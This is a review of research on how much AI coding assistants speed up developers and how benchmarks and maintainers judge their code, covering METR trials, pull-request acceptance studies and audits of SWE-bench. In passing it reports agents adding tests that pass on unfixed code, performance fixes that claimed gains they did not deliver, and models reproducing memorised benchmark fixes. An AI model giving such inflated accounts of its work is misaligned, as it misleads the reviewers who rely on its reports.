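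METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it considers its data very weak evidence of the size of the increase. It is considering shorter trials with higher pay, and trials that randomize people instead of tasks. Randomizing people would stop developers from choosing which tasks to submit for random assignment, but it would require some of them to give up AI entirely, which even more of them might refuse to do.

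### Estimates without a control group

Because trials have become hard to run, METR has also tried to estimate the time saved from 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions by seven of its technical staff in January 2026. It had a language model estimate, from a summary of each session, how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the successful part of the work without AI. METR then divided this estimate by the time the person had spent, counting each ten-minute window in which they typed at least one message.

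The resulting ratios ranged from about 1.5 to 13 across the seven people. The person with the highest ratio ran more than two main agents at once on average, while nobody else averaged much more than 1.5 agents. Running agents in parallel may well save time, but with so few people the pattern could have other causes.

METR treats these ratios as a rough upper limit on the real gain. The model's estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of the staff's own, and usually too high. The ratios also cover only the work people chose to give to an agent, which is just part of most working days.

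The research institute Epoch AI used a similar method on the public code of OpenAI's Codex. It had three models estimate how long each merged pull request from 41 core contributors would have taken by hand. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of the days a contributor worked contained more than 24 hours' worth of work by these estimates, up from 2% a year earlier. Their estimates often differed widely, and for a typical pull request the highest was 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch AI regards its figures as an upper limit, since engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently.

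In METR's survey of 349 technical workers, conducted between February and April 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR also asked, in three different ways, how much more valuable respondents' work had become, and the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times.

Even the lower figures may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. METR could inspect the public work of two of the seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions, and concluded that both had overstated the gain. METR's own employees, who know about the 2025 trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. The median respondent also recalled a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025, when METR's first trial was measuring a slowdown, though that trial studied different people doing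 different work.

### Why speed gains overstate value

Respondents reported a larger gain in speed than in value. Such a gap is likely even when people judge both correctly, because when a tool makes some tasks quicker, people do more of them, including some they would otherwise have skipped. METR (2026) calls this task substitution and illustrates it with an engineer who works eight hours a day.

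Without AI, writing a document takes an hour and so does a pull request, and the engineer does four of each. AI then halves the time for a pull request. The engineer keeps spending four hours on each kind of work and now produces four documents and eight pull requests. There are two ways to express the gain in speed:

- The old day's work would now take six hours instead of eight, a gain of 8/6 − 1, or 33%.
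- The new day's work would have taken twelve hours without AI instead of eight, a gain of 12/8 − 1, or 50%.

The gain in value lies between the two. The first figure leaves out the benefit of the extra pull requests. The second includes the full time that the four extra pull requests would have taken by hand, although the engineer had not thought them worth that much time before. If the value of a day's work is the square root of the number of documents times the number of pull requests, it rises from √16 to √32, or by 41%.

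These figures move further apart as the speedup grows. If a pull request used to take five hours and now takes one, they become 67% for the old work, 124% for value and 200% for the new work. METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for something that people do only because AI has made it quick. In a small sample of the pull requests from its transcripts, such tasks made up nearly half of the estimated time the work would have taken without AI.

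Transcripts and most questions about speed measure the gain on the new work, which is the largest of the three figures. That ordering depends on people choosing their tasks well and knowing where AI helps them, and the developers in the 2025 trial did not know where it helped.

Counts of code produced also overstate the gain in total output. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa, a researcher at METR, used a standard economic model to estimate the effect. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and AI helped with nothing else, total output would be √8, or about 2.8, times the earlier level. It would be lower if AI-written code uses more lines to do the same job, as the 2025 trial suggests it may.

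### The wider literature

Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed 45 papers on coding assistants and productivity. The papers used 187 different measures, and a typical paper used about five. Even task completion time was measured variously in minutes, as a percentage that developers estimated or as a rating on a scale. The reviewers judged the results too varied to average, so they counted how many results went in each direction.

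Of 167 results, 63% were positive, 23% neutral and 10% negative, and the rest were mixed. The more rigorous the measurement, the less favorable the picture:

| Kind of result | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| What developers perceived | 71% | 17% | 7% |
| What researchers measured objectively | 55% | 30% | 14% |
| Tendencies that papers described without a test | 81% | 6% | 13% |
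| Statistically tested results | 54% | 32% | 13% |

Some of the gap between perceived and measured results may come from how surveys word their questions. If a developer disagrees that AI has improved their productivity, the answer doesn't show whether AI made no difference or slowed them down. The counts also don't measure the size of an effect, and one paper can contribute several results. Still, the counts suggest that a survey showing large gains should carry less weight than a trial showing modest ones.

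*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of developers at Microsoft, summarizes the results of controlled experiments as mostly but not uniformly positive. Experiments that use developers' own work are more realistic but tend to be small. In one with 19 participants, AI resolved only about half of their real tasks.

### Why the results differ

The main trials differ in several ways at once. In the table, a minus sign means less time, and the interval for Cui and colleagues is calculated from their standard error.

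| Trial | Work | Tool | Outcome | Effect of AI (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | One small new program | Copilot, 2022 | Time to pass twelve tests | −56% (−89% to −21%) |
| Cui and colleagues | Normal company work | Copilot, 2022–2023 | Pull requests per week | 26% more (6% to 46%) |
| Becker and colleagues | Issues in projects the developers knew well | Mostly Cursor, early 2025 | Time, including changes after review | +19% (+2% to +39%) |
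| METR, returning developers | Issues in their own projects | AI tools from August 2025 on | Time per task | −18% (−38% to +9%) |
| METR, new developers | Issues in more varied projects | AI tools from August 2025 on | Time per task | −4% (−15% to +9%) |

The task and the developer's knowledge of the code explain part of the spread in results. Freelancers writing a server from a skeleton had a lot to type and twelve tests to check whether they had finished, so H was large and checking was quick. METR's experts could often make a change quickly by hand, and their projects had high standards that no test fully captured. The time account would therefore predict a smaller saving for them, even with the same tool.

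The tools also improved between the trials. The closest available test of their effect comes from the ten developers who took part in both of METR's trials, since their projects and skills changed little in a few months. They took 18% less time with AI in the second trial, while all sixteen developers in the first trial took 19% more. But the pay and the choice of tasks had also changed, and the two confidence intervals overlap slightly, so better tools are a likely but unproven cause of the difference.

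No trial of METR's size and design appears to cover the agents of the second half of 2026. The nearest is *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (October 2026), which compared robotics engineers working with and without an agent on two days at a company. The agent did at least as well as manual work on both days in only one task, which involved highly repetitive code that the engineers already understood. This surprised the researchers, whose earlier tests had shown that a language model could perform key steps of such work. They consider inexperience with agents a major factor. By the second day, the code written with the agent had partly caught up in quality and readability, but it mostly still worked less well than the manually written code. Two days are too short to show how much more the engineers would improve with practice.

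The measured gain also depends on which outcome is counted. Demirer and colleagues found that commits rose far more than releases. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) also cites their finding that software marketplaces gained more new applications without a corresponding rise in total use. A company that counts commits could therefore report a much larger gain from the same tools than one that counts releases or use.

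## Which tasks and which developers gain most

How much time an assistant saves depends on the task and on the developer delegating it. A task suits delegation if the developer can specify it quickly, the output is usually right, checking is quick and a missed fault does little harm. Routine chores in large codebases come closest to meeting these conditions.

### Meta's prepared chores

Meta uses a tool called RACER (Risk-Aware Code Editing and Refactoring) for such chores, which Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) describe in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*. Typical jobs include removing dead code (code the program no longer uses), moving code to a new framework, fixing style-checker warnings and writing tests. Each kind of job has a runbook, a prepared prompt with instructions, constraints and background. An agent makes, tests and submits the change, and developers review it. At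 the time of the study, RACER landed about 3,000 changes a week, 59% of them without human revision.

These chores suit an agent because their specification is clear and reusable. If an engineer spends eight hours on a runbook that then produces 1,000 changes, specifying each change takes about half a minute. Checking is also quick because programs do much of it. After an agent deletes an unused function, for instance, an automated build and tests can catch errors. Restoring the deleted lines brings back the old behavior, so these mistakes are easy to reverse, but a migration that rewrites stored customer data may be very hard to undo.

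A developer still has to read each change, unless its runbook qualifies for Meta's automated approval system.

A developer who needs the same mechanical edit in hundreds of files may do better to have an assistant write a codemod, a program that rewrites code, than to have it make the edits itself. Meta uses codemods as well as agents, and many of its codemods follow fixed rules. Engineers can vet a fixed-rule codemod once and then accept all its changes. A language model may handle each file differently, so Meta checks the model's changes one by one.

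### Which changes maintainers accept

Most evidence on other kinds of work comes from AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests that coding agents opened on GitHub. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 7,156 closed pull requests from the dataset. Each came from a project with at least 100 stars (GitHub's equivalent of likes) and had received a review or comment from someone other than its creator.

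| Type of change | Share merged |
|---|---|
| General maintenance, such as cleanup | 84.0% |
| Documentation | 82.1% |
| Formatting and style | 78.1% |
| Settings for automated tests and releases | 75.0% |
| Build system | 72.5% |
| Refactoring | 71.2% |
| New features | 66.1% |
| Bug fixes | 66.0% |
| Tests | 61.5% |
| Performance | 55.4% |

These pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025, so the order is more informative today than the percentages. Later data mostly support that order. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) studied 9,428 agent pull requests in Python projects up to November 2025. Maintainers merged narrow, well-defined changes more reliably than changes that required a lot of context, although the difference shrank in the last quarter of each project's period of agent use. The pattern is not universal.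 *On the Adoption of AI Coding Agents in Open-source Android and iOS* (2026) found that Android projects accepted every translation change but accepted features and refactoring less often, while acceptance in iOS projects hardly varied by type.

The kinds of work that maintainers accept most often make up a minority of what people give agents. Of the AIDev pull requests counted in *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026), 43% were new features, 24% were bug fixes and only 12% were documentation.

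Acceptance is a weak measure of quality, partly because it depends on who submits the change. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that projects merged 77% of agents' performance fixes from accounts that GitHub lists as the project's owner, but only 3 of 48 from accounts with no listed connection to the project. Owners can often merge their own agent's work. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) found that developers had merged their own pull requests in 95% of a sample of 2,019 from Claude Code, and that 90% of the sample had no approval from anyone else. During a suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model in mid-2026, the model's share of use fell from 82% to under 1%, but the same developers' merge rate stayed flat. If developers merge nearly everything, the merge rate can't show whether a better model produces better code.

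Projects also differ in how strict they are. Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, found that differences between projects accounted for about two fifths of the variation in how long agents' pull requests stayed open, even after allowing for the agent and the change. Rejection rates varied more between projects for agents' changes than for human ones. A rejection does not necessarily mean the code was bad. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a study in which only 35.7% of rejected agent pull requests were clear failures by the agent.

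Review practices may also explain why tests rank so low. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that projects that merge some changes without review left 69% of agents' test changes unreviewed, compared with 41% of refactorings and 25% of bug fixes. Pinna and colleagues excluded pull requests that nobody else had looked at, so the tests in their sample may be the more doubtful ones.

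### The evidence for each kind of work

Boilerplate, the repetitive code that a framework requires, is one of the safest things to delegate. Developers in *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (Vukovic, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) gave it as one of their reasons for using an assistant. In *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?*, the agent did best on highly repetitive code, and the robotics engineers appreciated having less monotonous typing to do.

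Migrations benefit similarly when the same pattern recurs in many places, though the places that don't fit the pattern need the most attention. *Beyond the Commit* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer at the bank BNY Mellon whose projects required upgrading 30 to 40 libraries, and who said they no longer visited Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers.

In a survey cited in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, developers enjoyed writing tests and documentation least and were most likely to hand them to AI, perhaps for that reason. But a test can pass without checking anything useful. When Qi and colleagues reran rejected performance fixes, several of the tests that agents had added also passed on the old, slow code. A developer can easily catch this by running a new test on the faulty version, where it should fail.

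The results of delegating a bug fix depend a lot on the agent and the size of the change. Pinna and colleagues found that maintainers accepted 83% of Codex's fixes but 46% of Devin's. The agents may have received different bugs in different projects, so this is not a clean comparison of their abilities. Research summarized in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) found that maintainers merged larger agent changes less often, which is a reason to delegate a small, specific fix instead of a vague complaint.

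An agent can save developers a lot of time writing code in an unfamiliar programming language. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (Quispe and Xu, 2026) followed 5,346 developers on GitHub. In the month they adopted Claude Code, the number of languages they used rose by 2.5, from an average of 0.9. Those who had worked in few languages started two to three times as many new ones as equally active developers with a broader range. Some may have installed the agent because they had already decided to start a project in a new language, so the agent may not have caused the whole increase. The study did not measure whether developers understood the code they published. Someone who can't read Rust can ask an agent for a Rust program and test what it does, but will have trouble finding a fault in the code.

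New features are harder to specify than chores, and there are usually several ways to build a feature. It can pass every test and still differ from what the user wanted. The time saved therefore varies widely, and it is safer to agree on the design before an agent writes the code.

Coding assistants are a poor fit for performance work unless somebody measures the result, because ordinary tests don't show whether a program has become faster. Qi and colleagues identified 1,262 agent fixes for performance problems and timed the code before and after 30 that projects had merged. Eighteen fixes delivered the claimed improvement, three delivered less than claimed, and nine brought no significant gain or made the program slower. Fourteen of the 30 also changed the program's behavior on inputs that the tests did not cover. The researchers chose fixes they could run in isolation, so these shares may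 not hold for performance work in general.

In one fix in the dataset, an agent changed an audio display to reuse its frequency calculations when the user zooms. The new code checked whether it already had the calculations for the current recording, but never stored which recording they belonged to, so the program kept recalculating them. The project's owner merged the faulty 19-line change after four minutes.

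Coding assistants are least suited to changes that depend on unwritten knowledge of a system, because the developer has to write that knowledge down first or discover during review that the agent lacked it. The best evidence is the slowdown METR measured in early 2025 among experts working on mature projects. Current agents can infer more from a codebase than earlier ones could, but no agent has access to a rule that only a maintainer knows.

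### Can developers predict where AI will help?

Developers seem to have some idea of which tasks AI will speed up. In METR's late-2025 trial, developers estimated how long each task would take with and without AI before learning whether they could use it. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis of the trial data, found a 12% speedup on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten by at least an hour. The speedup was 5% on the other tasks and 6% overall.

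The developers probably still expected too much, because a 12% speedup saves the hour they predicted only on tasks that take more than eight hours.

The difference between the two groups of tasks is only suggestive. TFD chose the one-hour cutoff after some experimentation, partly because it produced a larger difference, and gave no margin of error. TFD also roughly corrected for the tasks and developers missing from METR's data by assuming that half were missing and that AI helped those about as much as it did in the best cases in the data. This gave a speedup of 20%, which TFD did not offer as a best guess.

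### Knowing the subject matters more than knowing how to code

Anthropic's study of Claude Code sessions compared users by their expertise in the task they were doing. A language model read each transcript and rated the user on a five-point scale from novice to expert. An accountant who has never used Python can rate as an expert on a Python script for reconciling accounts, because they know which rules the script must enforce and notice when it mishandles the end of the month. A senior engineer asking a first question about Rust counts as a beginner.

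By the strictest measure, a session was a "verified success" if the model classified the user's goal as achieved and the transcript contained hard evidence, such as passing tests or a matching commit. Novices had verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. Novices had at least partial success in 77% of sessions, compared with 91% to 92% for the more experienced groups. These comparisons adjust for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the subject and whether the user worked in software.

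Expertise also helped when something went wrong. In sessions that ran into trouble, novices reached verified success 4% of the time and experts 15%. Novices gave up on 19% of these sessions without producing any code, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

A user's profession made less difference than their expertise in the subject. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. Most of the benefit of expertise came from basic competence, and deep mastery added only a little.

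The link between expertise and success may look stronger than it is, because the expertise ratings come from the same transcripts as the outcomes. One sign of expertise was that the user corrected Claude more often than Claude corrected the user, so a session that went badly could make its user look less expert. Anthropic also could not see whether anyone used the code afterwards.

These results are compatible with METR's finding that experts were slower with AI, because a session can succeed without saving any time. People who know exactly what the program should do but would be slow to write it, like the accountant, probably save the most time.

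### Seniority gives a mixed picture

Cui and colleagues found that newer and more junior developers tended to gain more from completion tools. Seniority is a less reliable guide to who gains most from agents. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* estimates that Microsoft engineers who adopted such agents in early 2026 merged 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have. Junior engineers and senior managers gained more than mid-level engineers, whose output rose by about 21% in weeks when they used an agent on three days. The gain looked especially large for people in their first year, but some of that may be because new employees speed up anyway as they settle in.

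Another study, by Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago, covered companies that used the code editor Cursor. According to RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, developers with 6.6 more years of experience accepted the agent's code 6% more often, whereas less experienced developers were more likely to accept completions. LeadDev reported that more experienced developers also asked the agent for plans and explanations more often. They may accept more code because they write better instructions or because they trust the agent more, so the higher acceptance rate doesn't establish that they save more time.

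Experienced developers seem to check more consistently. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (Cynthia, Das and Roy, 2026) compared a project's main contributors with occasional ones. The main contributors used agents more for documentation and tests, and more often made sure automated checks had passed before merging. Occasional contributors were more likely to merge without running any checks.

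### Faster writing and later corrections

The time saved in writing code overstates the total saving if someone then has to correct it. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) examined 475 merged agent pull requests and found that 45% were revised between submission and merge. Nearly half of these revisions fixed bugs, and 29% updated documentation. Cynthia and colleagues found a lower revision rate in a larger sample, with 74% of agents' pull requests merged unchanged.

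Suppose an assistant saves 30 minutes of writing on each of 20 changes, or 600 minutes in total. If nine of those changes then need 40 minutes of correction each, the corrections take 360 minutes, and the average saving falls from 30 minutes per change to 12. Reading all 20 changes reduces it further.

*Who Finishes the Job?* cites research showing that, after the merge, developers modify agents' code less often than human code, but that a larger share of those modifications correct faults. In Sarkar's study, however, companies merged 39% more changes after Cursor's agent became the default, and the share they had to undo did not rise significantly over the next six months.

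Developers can like an assistant that saves them little time. Chen and colleagues surveyed 2,989 developers at BNY Mellon and found that 86% were satisfied with Copilot, but about 60% reported saving less than an hour a week. One developer complained that Copilot returned the same wrong answer when asked to fix a mistake.

### Tasks ranked by suitability

Nobody has timed all these kinds of work side by side, so the savings below are judgments based on the evidence above. The most suitable tasks come first.

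| Task type | Usual saving | Main thing to check |
|---|---|---|
| Dead-code removal | Large across a big codebase | Whether anything still uses the code |
| Boilerplate | Large | Whether it follows the project's conventions |
| Migrations | Large if the same pattern recurs often | Places that don't fit the pattern, and changes to stored data |
| Test writing | Large for writing, smaller after checking | Whether each test fails on faulty code |
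| Small bug fixes | Moderate | Whether the fix removes the cause, including in parallel places |
| Work in an unfamiliar language | Large for writing, uncertain overall | Faults that only someone who knows the language would notice |
| New features | Varies widely | Whether the result is what the user wanted and fits the design |
| Performance work | Uncertain | Measured speed before and after, and unchanged results |
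| Changes that depend on unwritten knowledge | Small or negative | Assumptions about the system, with someone who knows it |

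## How often the output is correct, and by what standard

The time a developer saves depends on the chance that the output is acceptable, which in turn depends on the developer's standard. Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, a benchmark in which agents extend a program in stages, applies three standards to the same runs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra met the loosest standard at 69% of stages, the middle one at 32% and the strictest at 16%.

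### Tests of single functions

The earliest widely used standard was whether one short function works. In 2021, OpenAI released HumanEval, a set of 164 small Python problems. For each problem, the model receives a function's first line and a description of what the function should do, and a program runs the model's code against a few tests. The first Codex model solved about 29% on its first try.

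Current models solve nearly all problems of this kind. According to Salesforce's *VIBEPASS*, models such as Claude Opus 4.6 routinely exceed 90% on standard tests of code generation, although they still have trouble finding and fixing subtle bugs. By December 2026, 39 models had a perfect first-try score on SvelteBench, a set of small web-programming tasks. Such tests can no longer rank the leading models. They also leave out most of what makes a change risky, because no other code depends on the function being tested.

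### How SWE-bench Verified grades a patch

SWE-bench Verified sets a higher standard by requiring a working change to a real program. Its 500 tasks come from issues in 12 open-source Python projects, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. The agent receives the issue and the codebase as it stood before a human developer fixed the problem, and it returns a patch (a set of changed lines).

The grader applies the patch and runs two groups of tests that the agent has not seen. The first group failed before the human fix and passed after it, so these tests should pass if the patch resolves the issue. The second group passed both before and after the human fix, so a failure there means the patch has broken something else. Nobody reads the code, and a patch counts as correct if every test in both groups passes.

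OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 as a cleaned-up version of an older benchmark. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why OpenAI stopped using the benchmark in February 2026. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were limiting progress. It audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently and found that at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that rejected working code.

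That makes about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. An agent that solved all the remaining tasks but none of these would score about 84%, only three points above the best score at the time.

The second problem is that the issues and their fixes are public, and some were in models' training data, which inflates scores. Whale Alert's *OpenAI audit says popular SWE-bench Verified benchmark is ‘contaminated’* (2026) reports that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could reproduce exact fixes. A model that has memorized a fix can pass even a faulty test, so a high score can reflect memorization instead of skill.

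### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, which has longer and more realistic tasks, but later withdrew that advice too. The pass rate of leading models on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

The audit began with an automated filter, which flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI then reviewed these in two ways. In one review, agents ran the tests and inspected the code several times, and a researcher made the final judgment that 200 tasks were broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In the other, five experienced software engineers examined each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so any broken tasks among them would add to the total.

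Four kinds of fault turned up, which the online shop's delivery rule can illustrate:

- A test is too strict. The agent writes a working function called `ships_free`, but the test calls `is_delivery_free`, a name that appears only in the human developer's version.
- The task description is incomplete. The tests also check that vouchers don't count towards the 50 euros, which nobody could infer from the issue or the code.
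- The description is misleading. It promises free delivery "above 50 euros", while the tests expect it at exactly 50.
- The tests are too lax. They check the website's copy of the rule but not the mobile app's, so half a fix passes.

Lax tests matter most to a developer deciding whether to trust a passing change, because they let bad work pass, while the first three faults only make good work fail. Two careful audits of the same benchmark tasks disagreed about how common lax tests are. The engineers found them in 9.4% of the tasks, and the agent-assisted review found them in 4.1%.

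The two kinds of error can also cancel out in an average. If 70 of 100 patches are good, and the tests reject ten of the good ones but pass ten bad ones, the score is still 70%. That matches the true share of good patches, but one in seven of the patches that passed is bad.

The top score of 80.3% is odd, because if every broken task were impossible to pass, no model could score above 72.6% by the first count or 65.9% by the second. The best model must therefore have passed broken tasks worth at least 7.7 or 14.4 percentage points, which is more than the lax tests can explain. On the other broken tasks it passed, its code may have happened to meet an unstated requirement, or the original code may have been in its training data.

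### METR's study with maintainers

Even sound tests check only what the code does when it runs, but maintainers also have to work with the code afterwards. To measure how much this matters, METR showed patches from SWE-bench Verified to the projects' maintainers (*Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*, 2026).

METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects. Two work on scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one on Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one on pytest (a testing tool). The three projects account for 95 of the 500 tasks. The patches came from five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

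The maintainers reviewed 296 AI patches, 265 of which had passed the hidden tests, and 47 human patches that the projects had originally merged. METR did not tell them who had written each patch, though they may have recognized an old fix or a model's style. They worked in GitHub on a private copy of the project as it had stood at the time, and either accepted each patch or requested changes. METR paid them by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated the reviews highly.

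The review differed from a normal one in two ways. The maintainers could not run the project's automated checks, so METR told them the patches had passed a set of tests. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests in the patches, because the agents had not been told to write any, and this favored the AI patches.

### Adjusting for the human patches

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, even though their projects had already merged all of them, so they presumably rejected some good AI patches too. METR therefore expresses each AI score as a percentage of the human score. It divides the AI acceptance rates by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%. The AI test scores stay the same because the human patches all pass the tests.

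Averaged across the five models, an agent's patches passed the tests on about 56 of 100 issues, and maintainers would have merged about 21. Dividing 21 by 0.68 gives 31, so about 31 of the 56 passing patches were good enough by the standard that human patches met. The difference is about 25 percentage points, or 24.2 in METR's unrounded figures, with a standard error of 2.7. METR summarizes this as roughly half of passing patches not being mergeable.

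The adjusted acceptance rate, 31 out of 56 or about 55%, is useful for comparing AI patches with human ones. The unadjusted rate, 21 out of 56 or about 37%, is closer to what a developer would see if a strict maintainer judged each patch after one reading.

The adjustment rests on only 47 patches. By the usual formula for sampling error, the true human acceptance rate could be between about 55% and 81%, and METR's confidence intervals don't include this uncertainty. The adjusted gap would be about 18 points at 55% and about 30 at 81%, so it is clearly large, but its exact size is uncertain.

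The maintainers also rated how close each patch was to being mergeable, and the human patches averaged about 90%. When METR counted any patch rated above 80% as a success, the AI scores were still only about half of the test scores, so fussiness over details doesn't explain the gap either.

METR counted every patch that failed the tests as unmergeable, which would understate the agents' performance if the tests often rejected good patches. To check, the maintainers reviewed 31 failing patches covering 27 issues and found a valid patch for only one issue. Correcting for that rate barely changed METR's results. OpenAI's audit suggests that tests reject valid patches more often than this. Both results can be true, because a patch that fails an overly strict test can still be bad, and METR did not select its 31 patches at random.

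### Why the maintainers said no

Maintainers requested changes to some patches mainly because of poor code quality, such as wordy code or disregard for the project's conventions. More seriously, some patches broke other code, contained bugs or did not resolve the issue, even though they had passed every test.

The kinds of failure varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches that failed at the core task. They accepted patches from the next model, Claude Opus 4, hardly more often, but on many tasks where its predecessor had failed the tests, its patches had only quality problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5's gains were mostly in code quality. GPT-5 wrote noticeably worse code than the Anthropic models by the maintainers' standards.

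The time a rejection adds depends a lot on the reason for it. A reviewer may need two minutes to ask for a shorter function and the agent another two to write it, so r is small. A patch that passes the tests but misunderstands the issue may need a complete rewrite, and a reviewer who trusts the tests may not notice the mistake.

METR had each maintainer record, for each change they reviewed, how long the review took (c in the time account) and how long they would have needed to write the change themselves (H). METR's write-up reports neither time, so the study shows how often checking was necessary but not how long it took.

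The gap also varied between projects, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. One person reviewed all the pytest patches, so the larger gap there could reflect either the project's standards or that reviewer's strictness.

METR also converted the results into time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of about 50 minutes when judged by the tests, but about 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers' decisions. Both numbers are unreliable because most tasks in the benchmark have similar lengths, but METR considers the large difference between them its most robust finding about time horizons.

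### What METR's result does not cover

The agents in METR's study had one attempt and no feedback. The study would have counted the online shop's delivery fix as a failure, because the maintainer merged it only after a correction. METR does not claim that the models were incapable of producing mergeable work, and thinks better prompts and a round of feedback could solve many of the quality problems.

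The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since. METR could not establish whether mergeability was improving more slowly than test scores. Across all five models, mergeability gained 9.6 points less per year than test scores, but the difference shrank and was no longer statistically significant when METR left out GPT-5, the only model in the sample that had not led the benchmark at its release.

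The human fixes in the sample were also short, changing about 17 lines on average, so "roughly half" describes small repairs to mature projects with demanding maintainers. An agent has more opportunities to go wrong in a larger change, and a less demanding project would accept more of the agent's patches.

### FrontierCode's blocking criteria

Having maintainers read every patch is too slow for comparing dozens of models, so Cognition's benchmark FrontierCode uses standards that maintainers write down in advance. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version, which has 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. More than 20 developers who maintain those projects built the tasks, spending over 40 hours on each.

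Every task has a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. Some criteria are blockers, meaning that the maintainer would refuse to merge a change that failed them. Blockers usually concern correctness, but a maintainer can also block a change because it is slow or touches files it should leave alone. The other criteria cover qualities such as readability. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero, and any other patch scores the weighted share of the rubric that it meets. If fixing the app's copy of the delivery rule were a blocker in the shop's rubric, a well-written patch that missed that copy would score zero, while a clumsy one that fixed both copies might score 0.7.

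Tests and build commands check what a program can verify, an automatic check limits which files and how many lines the patch may change, and a language model judges style. Another tool addresses the main weakness of strict tests by adapting them when a working solution uses different names. Before a task goes into the benchmark, its creator tries to write a bad solution that passes the rubric, then writes a good but unusual one to see whether it fails. According to Cognition's own analysis, this grading misjudges solutions 81% less often than other leading benchmarks do.

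One task shows that a blocker can involve more than what the code does. A C++ project prints warnings from many places, and the agent is asked to create a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, and use it for every warning. The function adds the prefix `warning:` and sends the text to standard error, the channel for error messages. Some warnings run over several lines. The maintainer wants the whole message to go through `LOG_WARNING()`, but Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent only the first line through it and wrote the rest directly to `std::cerr`, the C++ name for standard error.

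Both versions print the same text, so an ordinary test can't distinguish them. But if somebody later changes `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, the patched code would send the first line of each warning to the file and the rest to the screen. The task was meant to put all warnings under the control of one function, so the maintainer's objection is reasonable. Still, the patch scores zero, the same as one that does nothing, even though a reviewer who noticed the problem could have it fixed in a minute.

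Claude Opus 4.8 had the best score when Cognition launched the benchmark in June 2026. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* gives its result on SWE-Bench Pro, so its performance can be compared across several standards:

| Test | What counts | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| SvelteBench | Passing tests on a small web component | 100% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Passing all tests for a change to a real program | 69.2% |
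| FrontierCode 1.0, all 150 tasks | Clearing every blocker, then meeting the rubric | 51.8% |
| FrontierCode 1.0, hardest 100 | The same | 34.3% |
| FrontierCode 1.0, hardest 50 | The same | 13.4% |

Scores decline from SvelteBench to FrontierCode because the standard gets stricter and the tasks get harder. In the last three rows, only the difficulty changes. METR's comparison better isolates the effect of the standard because it applies two standards to the same patches. A model's results can also vary widely between benchmarks. The successor model, Claude Fable 5, scored 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro and 29.3% on the hardest FrontierCode tasks.

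### The results of version 2.0

Cognition raised the standard again in October 2026 with FrontierCode 2.0, which has 43% more blocking criteria per task and uses 55% more projects. Its reference solutions change 89% more lines than those of version 1.1, an intermediate revision.

Many of the new criteria concern thoroughness. They cover unstated requirements that an agent should be able to infer from the request and the existing code, such as fixing the same bug in a parallel place. They are meant to catch patches that appear to answer the request but leave a serious fault behind.

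| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
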